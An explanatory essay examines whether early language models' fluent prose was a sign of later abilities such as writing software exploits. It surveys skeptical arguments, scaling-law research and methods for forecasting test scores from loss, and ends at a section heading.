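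Codex strongly supports the claim that program code is just more text, because it learned to program by predicting code. It gives much weaker support to the view that fluency is a sign of general ability. GPT-3 was almost fifteen times larger and wrote news articles that readers could hardly distinguish from a journalist's, so anyone who judged the two models by their prose would have wrongly picked GPT-3 as the better programmer. The training method carried over from English to chess and Python, but each new skill depended on the right training data.

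### Does better prediction require better reasoning?

Branwen argued that if a model could predict every text as well as a person, it would be hard to deny that it understood everything. GPT-3 is an awkward case for this standard because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong, even though Shlegeris and colleagues later found that it guessed the next token correctly nearly twice as often as people did. The comparison is rough, since their test counted correct guesses about tokens, while Branwen had in mind loss per character. Still, a model's vast knowledge of phrases, names and formats can evidently raise its average score above the human one even when its reasoning is much worse than a person's.

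Text also leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. A mathematician publishes a proof without the failed attempts that came before it. A security researcher's report describes the exploit that worked and may omit the two weeks spent on ones that didn't. Many attackers publish nothing. A model can in principle reconstruct the missing steps, but its training text contains few examples of the trial and error that exploit development requires.

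Another difficulty is that a language model predicts what an author would probably write, which may be wrong. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that GPT-2 was only predicting how a chess game would continue. If its opponent blundered, it might play badly too, because the moves so far would look like a game between two bad players. Programmers' code also contains mistakes, and a model that predicts it accurately will reproduce some of them. This limits how reliable a model's programs can become through prediction alone. However, predicting text can sometimes be harder than writing it. An author who multiplies 89 by 97 can write "the factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" in a few seconds, while a model that has read only the first half of the sentence has to find the factors.

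### What Alexander and Branwen predicted

Alexander and Branwen were right that general ability would grow, when many experts expected progress to stall. Alexander wrote that a text predictor might one day master reason and mathematical proof. *Implications of GPT-2*, a forum post, suggested that a later version might imitate AI safety researchers well enough to solve their problem. These predictions were about broad intellectual power and did not specify which abilities would come first.

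Branwen did not predict in his essay that models would write exploits, and he admitted that the argument could predict little. He estimated that training with a thousand times more computing power would cut GPT-3's loss by about another 30 percent, but he didn't know what new abilities that would bring and knew of nobody who did. By December 2020 he had found almost no researcher willing to say publicly what a larger model would be able to do. He added that nobody was on record predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

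He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one based on natural logarithms. In bits, GPT-3's loss was about 2.5, so the drop was closer to a quarter. This doesn't weaken his broader case, since it means that a smaller improvement in prediction brought the same new abilities. But it shows that people could only loosely connect a given fall in loss to a given skill.

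He did give dates, though he called the calculation irresponsible. A model would match people at predicting text in 2027 if the computing power used for the largest models kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if developers waited until such a model cost about $1 billion to train. He didn't link either date to any particular ability, dangerous or otherwise.

In a later appendix, Branwen came closer to describing the danger. He argued that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who pursue goals, including malicious ones, and that users would connect such models to browsers and other tools as soon as they could. Software attacks need persistence and access to tools, but the same reasoning applies to fraud, booking flights and running a shop, so it would not have given a forecaster a reason to look for exploits in particular.

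### Text prediction or post-training

In the original argument, later abilities come from better text prediction, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from other sources, including post-training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing programs that work, so the model does not need to imitate a human author or repeat the author's mistakes.

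Pre-training still matters, because reinforcement learning needs some success to build on. If a model writes a working program once in a hundred tries, training can reward that try, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. This makes it hard to tell how much each stage contributes, since the skills that post-training strengthens may have first come from text prediction.

Branwen partly foresaw this combination. In 2020 he described a scheme that seemed far-fetched at the time, in which a much larger model, trained on text, video and other data, would be the core of a reinforcement learning system that practiced thousands of tasks, including coding. He asked whether people would soon be discussing such a scheme casually. A note added to the essay in October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes."

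That is an impressive forecast of how developers would build AI, but it weakens the case that fluency is a sign of general ability, because a model's abilities depend partly on which tasks developers choose to reward. A forecaster in 2019 could have learned from GPT-2's prose that text prediction worked remarkably well, but not that companies would later spend heavily on training models to write and test software.

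## The view that fluency is a misleading sign

Other readers of GPT-2's output agreed that the model wrote well but denied that this was evidence of much else. A person who writes a clear page about tax law probably knows some tax law. The skeptics held that this inference fails for a program that has learned only from text. Some of them also argued that such a program could never acquire the missing abilities, a much bolder claim that needs separate evidence.

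### Text that passes when skimmed

GPT-2's samples look best to someone who skims them for style and striking words. OpenAI's sample about unicorns reads like a science press release, and its sample about stolen nuclear material reads like a news story. A reader who slows down and checks whether one sentence fits with the next starts to notice problems.

In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes typing the false claim that vaccines cause autism into an online demo of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model continued with a confident passage and links to two scientific papers. The papers exist, but neither has anything to do with vaccines or autism. The passage also contradicts itself, because it asserts that vaccines cause autism and later states that they may not. Mitchell needed several tries to get text even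 that good, and another time GPT-2 wrote that boiling water turns into iced water.

Mitchell suspected that readers supply much of the meaning themselves, as people did in the 1960s with Eliza, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Someone who reads that Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot assumes that a medical professional gave the shot, that it hurt, and that Susan wanted to avoid the flu, though none of this is in the sentence. Mitchell thought GPT-2 had no such knowledge of the world.

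GPT-2's record score on the Winograd Schema Challenge was weaker evidence against this view than it seemed. Working out what a pronoun refers to, as the test requires, should take knowledge of the world, but some of the questions contain giveaways. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can pick the lions because "lions" appears near "predators" more often than "zebras" does. When researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tested GPT-2 on new questions without giveaways, its score fell from about 70 percent to 51 percent, where guessing gives 50. This was a reason to distrust GPT-2's test scores as well as its prose.

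### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), tried to settle the matter by argument rather than by testing individual models. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out that intention. Language models are trained on a huge number of expressions but never on the intentions behind them, so Bender and Koller argued that the models have no way to learn which intention belongs to which expression.

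They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only need to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A gives the words their meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

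Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with the same emergency. One of the first five responses was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was an encouraging hashtag. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

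Bender and Koller's example about software is more directly relevant to exploits. They argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what the programs do when they run, could not work out a program's output because the code alone does not include that information. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They thought it would then be learning from more than form.

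This concession greatly limits the argument's use for forecasting. Bender and Koller also exempted systems that receive further training on tasks such as reading comprehension. Reinforcement learning on code supplies the results of running programs, which the Java example leaves out. Software is also an unusually easy subject for a machine that cannot see or touch anything, because a model with the right tools can try out an exploit, which the octopus cannot do with a coconut catapult. Even if Bender and Koller are right about text alone, their argument gives no reason to expect that a model trained with reinforcement learning on code will be unable to attack software.

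### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) defend a more cautious version of the skeptical view in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language in the world). Formal competence includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. Functional competence draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people. Fluency is mostly formal competence, though keeping a long text coherent also requires some functional competence.

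The distinction comes from research on the brain. Scans show a network of regions that responds when people hear or read sentences but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer programs. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, typically after a stroke, yet some can still play chess and do sums. The finding about programs counts against the view that code is just more text, but language models may not be organized as brains are. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the models have a similar separation and suggests that developers may need new designs or training methods if they don't. *Large Language Models* (2023), which compares the distinction with Bender and Koller's, treats it as useful whether or not one accepts the evidence from the brain.

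Mahowald and colleagues' most useful finding for forecasters is that strong formal competence appeared in models of about GPT-2's size and then leveled off. One model trained on only roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86 percent at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 89 percent for people. Functional competence was still patchy when they wrote, and often depended on extra training for the task in question. For example, models recognize "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English but can have trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics.

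Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. They also reject the inference that a model which reasons badly must be a poor model of language. They leave open the possibility that models could gain functional competence, because they think text describes so much of the world that a model could in principle learn much about it from text alone.

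### Small models that write well

Two experiments from 2023 deliberately separated fluency from ability. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked how small a model can be and still write coherent English. The smallest GPT-2 rarely stays coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that web text was too varied for models of that size, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they required each one to include three random words from a list of about 1,500. They then trained very small models only on these stories and had GPT-4 grade how well each model finished about 50 new ones.

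| Model | Grammar (out of 10) | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| Story model, under 10 million parameters | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Story model with the best grammar | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The best story model came within 0.13 points of GPT-4 on grammar, although it was trained only on stories for small children and could not have written working code. Grammar scores also leveled off earlier in training than the other two scores.

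The experiment only partly supports the skeptics, because the story models could reason a little. In one prompt, a girl who likes cats and dogs asks her mother for a dog, and her mother says no. A model with 33 million parameters had the girl ask her father for a cat, while one with 2.5 million had her ask her mother for a dog again. Eldan and Li argue that coherent writing itself requires some knowledge and reasoning. That seems right, but writing a story for toddlers takes only a tiny part of the reasoning needed to write an exploit.

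### Models that imitate ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied a case in which fluency had already misled people. Developers were training freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, and many reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The researchers trained imitation models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 paid raters then compared an imitation model's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70 percent of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good.

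Tests with right and wrong answers gave a very different result. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Coding did not improve either. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used one 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. In one case it explained the difference between two machine learning methods in the same layout as ChatGPT but got everything wrong.

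The researchers left out coding prompts because they did not think the raters could judge the answers reliably. Raters would have the same trouble with exploits, since most people cannot tell a working exploit from a convincing fake by reading it. Replacing the raters with GPT-4 did not solve the problem, because its ratings showed the same trends.

The raters judged overall quality, which is broader than fluency, and their ratings were somewhat informative. They gave higher ratings to imitation models built on larger base models, which also did better on the tests. The ratings became misleading when models were trained directly for style. Companies that sell chatbots have good reason to train for a pleasant style, so prose is probably an even worse guide to a commercial model's abilities than it was to GPT-2's.

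### A sign that every model shows

Fluency is not sufficient for writing exploits, since the story models are fluent but cannot write them. It may not be strictly necessary either, because people with aphasia can reason with hardly any language. But for language models it is close to necessary in practice, because they learn grammar first.

A necessary condition is most informative when it is missing. In the mid-2010s the best language models still wrote sentences such as "it is less favorable to the good boy for when to remove her bigger", an example that Mahowald and colleagues quote. Nobody had to worry that such a model would write exploits. Once a model is fluent, this reassurance is gone, but how much reason there is to worry depends on how many other models are fluent too. By Bayes' rule,

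P(exploits | fluent) = P(exploits) × P(fluent | exploits) / P(fluent)

P(exploits) is the chance that a model, or a successor built the same way, will write exploits. Because P(fluent | exploits) is at most 1, learning that a model is fluent can multiply P(exploits) by at most 1/P(fluent).

Suppose 2 of 100 text-writing programs will lead to a model that writes exploits, and both are fluent. If only 5 of the 100 are fluent, learning that a program is fluent raises the chance that it is one of the two twentyfold, from 2 percent to 40 percent. If 95 are fluent, the chance rises only to about 2.1 percent. The dangerous programs write equally well in both cases, but fluency is nearly useless as a sign in the second because almost all the harmless programs are fluent too.

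Measuring how fluent each model is would not help a forecaster much, because the differences are too small. A model trained on stories for toddlers is almost as good as GPT-4 at grammar.

The calculation applies to the question of which models will become dangerous. In 2019 people were also asking whether text prediction had a future, and GPT-2's prose was good evidence that it did, because hardly any earlier program could write a coherent page.

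### Marcus and his critics

In 2019 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no direct way of handling compositionality, which means building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. For example, understanding the sentence "The moon is 240,000 miles from the Earth" requires knowing that it refers to two objects and a distance. Marcus attributed this gap to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which he thought captured only complex correlations.

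Gary Marcus's January 2020 essay in The Gradient opens with The Economist's interview with GPT-2, in which the model produced a fluent answer naming AI as the most important technology to watch. The essay then shows how badly GPT-2 failed at trivial tasks. The Next Web (2020) reported his broader claim that deep learning would not get anywhere near human-level intelligence without what he called deep understanding. He did not change his mind after GPT-3, and in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

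Marcus's critics found an answer in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. In it he argued that a neural network can follow rules without appearing to, and that the networks that were best at forming English past tenses came closest to following rules. By that standard GPT-2 was a remarkable discovery. Its verbs agreed with their subjects and its clauses fitted together, which should have fascinated linguists whether it had learned to build sentences from parts or had shown that a program can write well without doing so.

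This is a good reply to anyone who dismissed GPT-2 as uninteresting, though Marcus could answer that compositionality is about what sentences mean and not just how they are arranged. But the reply doesn't weaken the skeptics' view of forecasting. Anyone who gives it concedes that GPT-2 knew almost nothing about the world, and finds the model interesting because it could write so well anyway.

### Abilities that arrived later

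The stronger reply is that many of the failures soon disappeared. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander described a cycle. Someone releases an impressive model. A critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that they require true intelligence. Months or years later, a bigger model of the same kind does them easily, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks. Later versions of GPT fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists, as *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* recounts. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

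Some of these successes may be less impressive than they look. Mahowald and colleagues warn that a model can score well on a test simply because the questions were in its training data, and a critic's published examples are easy to find online. This can hardly explain GPT-3's three-digit addition, which the model learned only by predicting text. OpenAI published that result in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference in July, which suggested that no pure language model could add three and five.

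### Weak evidence or an impossible goal

GPT-3's arithmetic is strong evidence against the claim that text prediction could never lead to such abilities. If anything, though, it supports the claim that fluency is weak evidence of them, because one version of GPT-3 was far better at arithmetic than another, even though readers could hardly tell their prose apart.

The skeptics differed in how far they committed to the stronger claim. Mahowald and colleagues avoided it. Mitchell wrote that she would bet against more layers and more data producing a computer that converses like the one on *Star Trek*, but she admitted that speech recognition had already become very accurate without any understanding. Bender and Koller argued about what is possible in principle, but their argument concerned meaning, which is not the same as ability. They considered what would follow if a model trained separately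 on texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on paired translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If success at a task can always be explained this way, their argument cannot be used to predict which tasks a model will fail.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar distinction in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters ...* between whether a machine can match a human ability and whether it works the way the human mind does. An airplane flies, but not the way a bird does. Pinker saw the blunders that Marcus and Davis collected mainly as evidence about the human mind. Whether a model works like a human mind doesn't matter to someone responsible for a hospital's computers, because an exploit does the same damage whether or not the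 model that wrote it understood anything.

The failures of early models misled forecasters too. Neither GPT-2's prose nor its trouble with three plus five was a good guide to whether its successors would write exploits. By 2026 a language model was writing working exploits. This does not disprove Bender and Koller's argument about learning from text alone, since developers by then no longer relied on text alone. But anyone who had used that argument to decide whether to prepare for AI-written exploits would have been unprepared.

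## Does success at predicting text forecast success at tasks?

People who saw GPT-2 as the start of something general expected better prediction of text to bring better results at tasks, but the skeptics doubted it. Readers' opinions of a model's prose cannot settle this, because people soon stop noticing differences between fluent models. Loss is more useful, since it keeps falling after the prose becomes hard to fault. Researchers can also forecast the loss of a model nobody has trained yet, often very accurately, but it is much less clear that they can forecast what the model will be able to do.

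### How loss falls with computing power

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each. They found a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training cuts the loss by the same percentage:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, in natural logarithms, and C is the computing power. The constant C₀ has no deeper meaning, since it depends on how the model splits text into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, sets how quickly the loss falls. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude in computing power, and the shape of the model, such as its number of layers,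 made little difference.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the law must fail eventually, because text is not perfectly predictable and the loss cannot reach zero. Later versions therefore add a floor, as in the formula that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since even a perfect predictor cannot determine which of several sensible words an author chose. A / C^α is the part of the loss that more computing power can remove, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as valid over a limited range rather than universally, because the slope can differ between ranges.

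Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve results on language tasks. They warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, just as economic growth figures do not show which technologies produced the growth.

### The Chinchilla correction

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. With ten times as much, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. They traced part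 of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. Developers lower this rate as training proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has separate terms for size and text:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

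N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The floor is 1.69. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training. To test their conclusion, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The losses in the table come from putting both models' sizes into the formula. The last two rows are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

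| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Computer security questions | 65% | 76% |
| College mathematics questions | 37% | 32% |

Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, and the two models' losses differed by about 3 percent. The formula correctly predicted which model would be better. But it could not have predicted that scores would rise 11 points in computer security and fall 5 points in college mathematics, though the fall may be due to chance.

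Later researchers found that the formula was less precise than it looked. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce it and concluded that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published margins of error were narrow enough to require over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) measured the points in one of the original charts and found a margin of error more than forty times as wide for the rate at which model size should grow. Both checks still supported the main finding that model size and the amount of text should grow together.

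Developers often use a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this rule only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. Many developers train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. A forecaster who knows only how much computing power a developer used therefore cannot be sure of the loss.

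Small models are also harder to extrapolate from than the neat curves suggest. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted power laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no power law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. That law worked for models up to about eight times larger. Beyond that, estimates from different samples of runs diverged, mainly because each had the curve levelling off at a different value.

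### From loss to accuracy

A two-step forecast uses a set of small models to fit two curves, one relating computing power to loss and the other relating loss to accuracy on a test. For a planned model, the first curve gives the expected loss, and the second converts that loss into an expected accuracy.

The second curve is usually S-shaped. A model that is far too weak scores no better than guessing, and a very strong one cannot score above 100 percent, so most of the improvement happens in between. Suppose that accuracy on an invented test follows this curve:

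accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × (L − 2.00)))

Now suppose that the loss of the finished model is 0.05 lower than the forecast, an error of 2 or 3 percent.

| Forecast loss | Actual loss | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 2.25 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 2.00 | 1.95 | 50% | 73% |
| 1.70 | 1.65 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The error hardly matters at either end of the curve, but it changes the score by 23 points in the steep middle. The date forecast is much less wrong than the score forecast. According to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, reducing the loss from 2.00 to 1.95 takes about 1.7 times as much computing power. If developers double their computing power every six months, they would reach that in four or five months.

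This assumes that the forecaster knows where the steep part of the curve is. Suppose every existing model has a loss of at least 2.40. If the middle of the curve is at 2.00, the best model gets 0.03 percent of answers right, and if it is at 1.80, the best model gets 0.0006 percent. On a test with a few hundred questions, both look like zero. Getting from 2.00 to 1.80 takes about eight times as much computing power, or a year and a half at the same pace. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not help, because there are no results yet from which to tell which curve is right. Forecasters are normally in this position when no model has yet displayed the dangerous capability.

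### GPT-4's advance predictions

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises on which it had tested Codex. This time it predicted success directly from computing power, without using the loss, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

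Forecasting a programming score from such small models was an achievement, and OpenAI recorded its predictions before training had finished. But the method averages the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero, so OpenAI could use only problems that every small model had solved at least once, given enough tries. It suspected that the same pattern held for the harder problems but could not check. A warning about exploits would have had to cover problems that small models never solve.

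The GPT-4 Technical Report states that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4's results were also very uneven, around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam but below the 5th on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Knowing its loss precisely in advance would not have been enough to predict that difference.

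### Equal loss, unequal results

Two models can predict text equally well but perform differently on tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 730 million parameters to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Among models close to that minimum, the larger ones did better at classification tasks despite having almost identical losses. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. When the researchers added a training objective meant to harm task performance, models did worse on the tasks at the same loss.

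A giant look-up table shows how this can happen. In principle, it could store the right probabilities for every gap in every text. Its loss would be as low as possible, but it would contain nothing that further training could easily adapt to another task. Loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, and a model can arrive at the same probabilities in many ways. Liu and colleagues saw the effect most clearly near the minimum loss, which models of real text had not reached, so it may be weaker in practice.

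Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found the opposite difference in models trained on real text. At the same loss, smaller models could beat larger ones on a test called C-Eval, perhaps because they had needed more training to reach that loss. So a forecaster can't simply add a correction for size.

The choice of training text probably matters more than any of this. Lourie and colleagues argue that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but that this no longer holds when the data differ. For example, Codex, which was trained on public code, solved programming problems, while the much larger GPT-3 solved none of them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that models trained only on general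 web text got steadily better at answering general questions but stayed at chance level on mathematics and code. The models learned both subjects when a quarter of the text was code and mathematics.

People outside a company rarely know what text it uses. OpenAI, for instance, did not disclose how it had put together GPT-4's training data.

### Recent successes and failures

Several groups have forecast test scores well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, used the two-step method, as did Meta in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Krajewski and colleagues worked directly from computing power to accuracy with the formula

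−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If ten times as much computing power halves the left side, accuracy rises from 1 percent to 10, then to 32, 56, 75 and 87 percent, so this curve is S-shaped too. Xu and colleagues gave each of their small models 100 tries at every question and grouped questions on which success rose in a similar way. They then forecast the groups with a clear trend and converted the result into a score for the whole test.

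| Forecast | Models used | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 3 billion parameters | 7 and 13 billion parameters | 5% and 10% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6 × 10²¹ operations of training | Up to 6.7 times as much computing power | 2.0 points on average over 12 tests |
| Xu and colleagues | 122 million to 12 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters, about 27 times as much computing power | 1.6 points on average over 8 tests |
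| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 10²² operations of training | Flagship model, over four orders of magnitude | Slight underestimate |

Researchers disagree about whether to use loss to forecast accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that predicting loss from computing power, then accuracy from loss, worked much better than predicting accuracy directly from computing power. Krajewski and colleagues found the reverse, with average errors of about 2 percent for the direct method and more than 6 percent for the two-step method. They attribute the larger errors to the second step, which magnifies errors from the first. Xu and colleagues also got poor results from the two-step method, with an average error of 5.3 points and a worst case of 9.4.

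All these successes depended on evidence that the ability had already appeared in some model. Chen and colleagues' method applies only after models have begun to do better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Meta used older, larger models to work out how loss relates to accuracy, so it did not have to guess the upper part of the curve. Xu and colleagues discarded questions that no small model had solved in 100 tries, because they could not estimate when larger models would begin to solve them. They also adjusted their forecast using the scores of Qwen2-72B, a finished model about the same size as their target. Without this adjustment, their average error rose to 2.7 points, which is still good. But forecasters cannot make such an adjustment for the first model of its kind, because no comparable finished model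 exists.

Looking at more tasks reveals cases where success at predicting text does not forecast success at tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance changed direction, jumped, showed no clear trend, or fell as loss improved.

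Even the text used to measure loss could change the conclusion. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to learn faster on a test of questions in conversation than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. Scores on the same test of common sense improved steadily in one set of experiments but went up and down in another, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

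These results don't contradict the successes. Krajewski and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each controlled the training text and the design of their models, chose well-known tests, and left out results too close to chance. Under those conditions, forecasts several times beyond the existing models can be accurate to within a few points. Lourie and colleagues found that a forecaster who doesn't choose the tasks in advance could expect a smooth trend only 39 percent of the time, though they thought better methods might improve this. Someone who wants to warn about a particular danger can't choose the task, so the 39 percent is probably the better guide to their chances.

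### Forecasting tasks from other tasks

A forecaster can also use results on easier tasks instead of loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 publicly available models without training any. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, much as a student who is good at algebra is usually good at geometry, so a few numbers, treated as measures of general ability, can summarize most of the differences between models. In this account, families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into these general abilities. Performance on a complicated task then follows an S-shaped curve as the abilities increase.

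Ruan and colleagues used simpler tests to predict performance on some tasks that are closer to real work. They could precisely predict how well GPT-4 and similar models would do as agents, meaning programs that carry out a task over many steps. They could also predict how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering.

Scores on simpler tests, such as programming tests, are a more promising basis than loss for forecasting a model's ability to write exploits, because programming is much closer to that task than predicting the average web page is. But the forecast works only while performance on the dangerous task continues to track general abilities. If a developer trained a model heavily on security work, it could perform better there than its general abilities would suggest. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, the scores on the simpler tests must also be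 forecast.

### Post-training, tools and longer reasoning

Most studies that link loss to tasks use models straight from pre-training. Xu and colleagues avoided any instruction training before their tests because even a small amount can change the scores considerably. Leaving out post-training was less of a problem in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it, on average, and credited the model's exam results mainly to pre-training. Post-training has since accounted for more of the gains.

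Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at fixing programs without lowering its loss on web text. Two models with the same loss after pre-training can end up with very different abilities if one company then spends a month training its model to find bugs. Further pre-training on carefully chosen text can also make a forecast less accurate. When Xu and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens of high-quality text, after about 8 trillion of the ordinary mix, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 48 to 53 percent, below the 56 they had predicted. Across all eight tests the average error was 2.2 points, so forecasts can remain fairly accurate after some extra training if the small models used to make them receive it too.

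Longer reasoning also weakens the link between predicting text and succeeding at tasks. When a model answers at once, its success depends on the probability it gives to the right answer, which loss measures. When it first writes several pages of reasoning, it can reach the answer by many routes, and the probability of any one route is a poor predictor of its chance of success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this case, although their forecasts still worked reasonably well.

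A model can also try more than once. Krajewski and colleagues found that success on programming problems rose predictably with the number of attempts, and that extra attempts helped more when the model had received more training. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent try has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. This matters a great deal for exploits, because an attacker needs only one that works and can usually tell when one has. Tools further improve the model's chances. A debugger, for example, shows it what a program is doing in memory, which it can't see when researchers calculate the model's loss on a fixed piece of text.

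All of these make a model more capable than one would predict from its loss, so a forecaster who relies on loss alone is more likely to warn about exploits too late than too early.

### Multiple-choice tests and exploits

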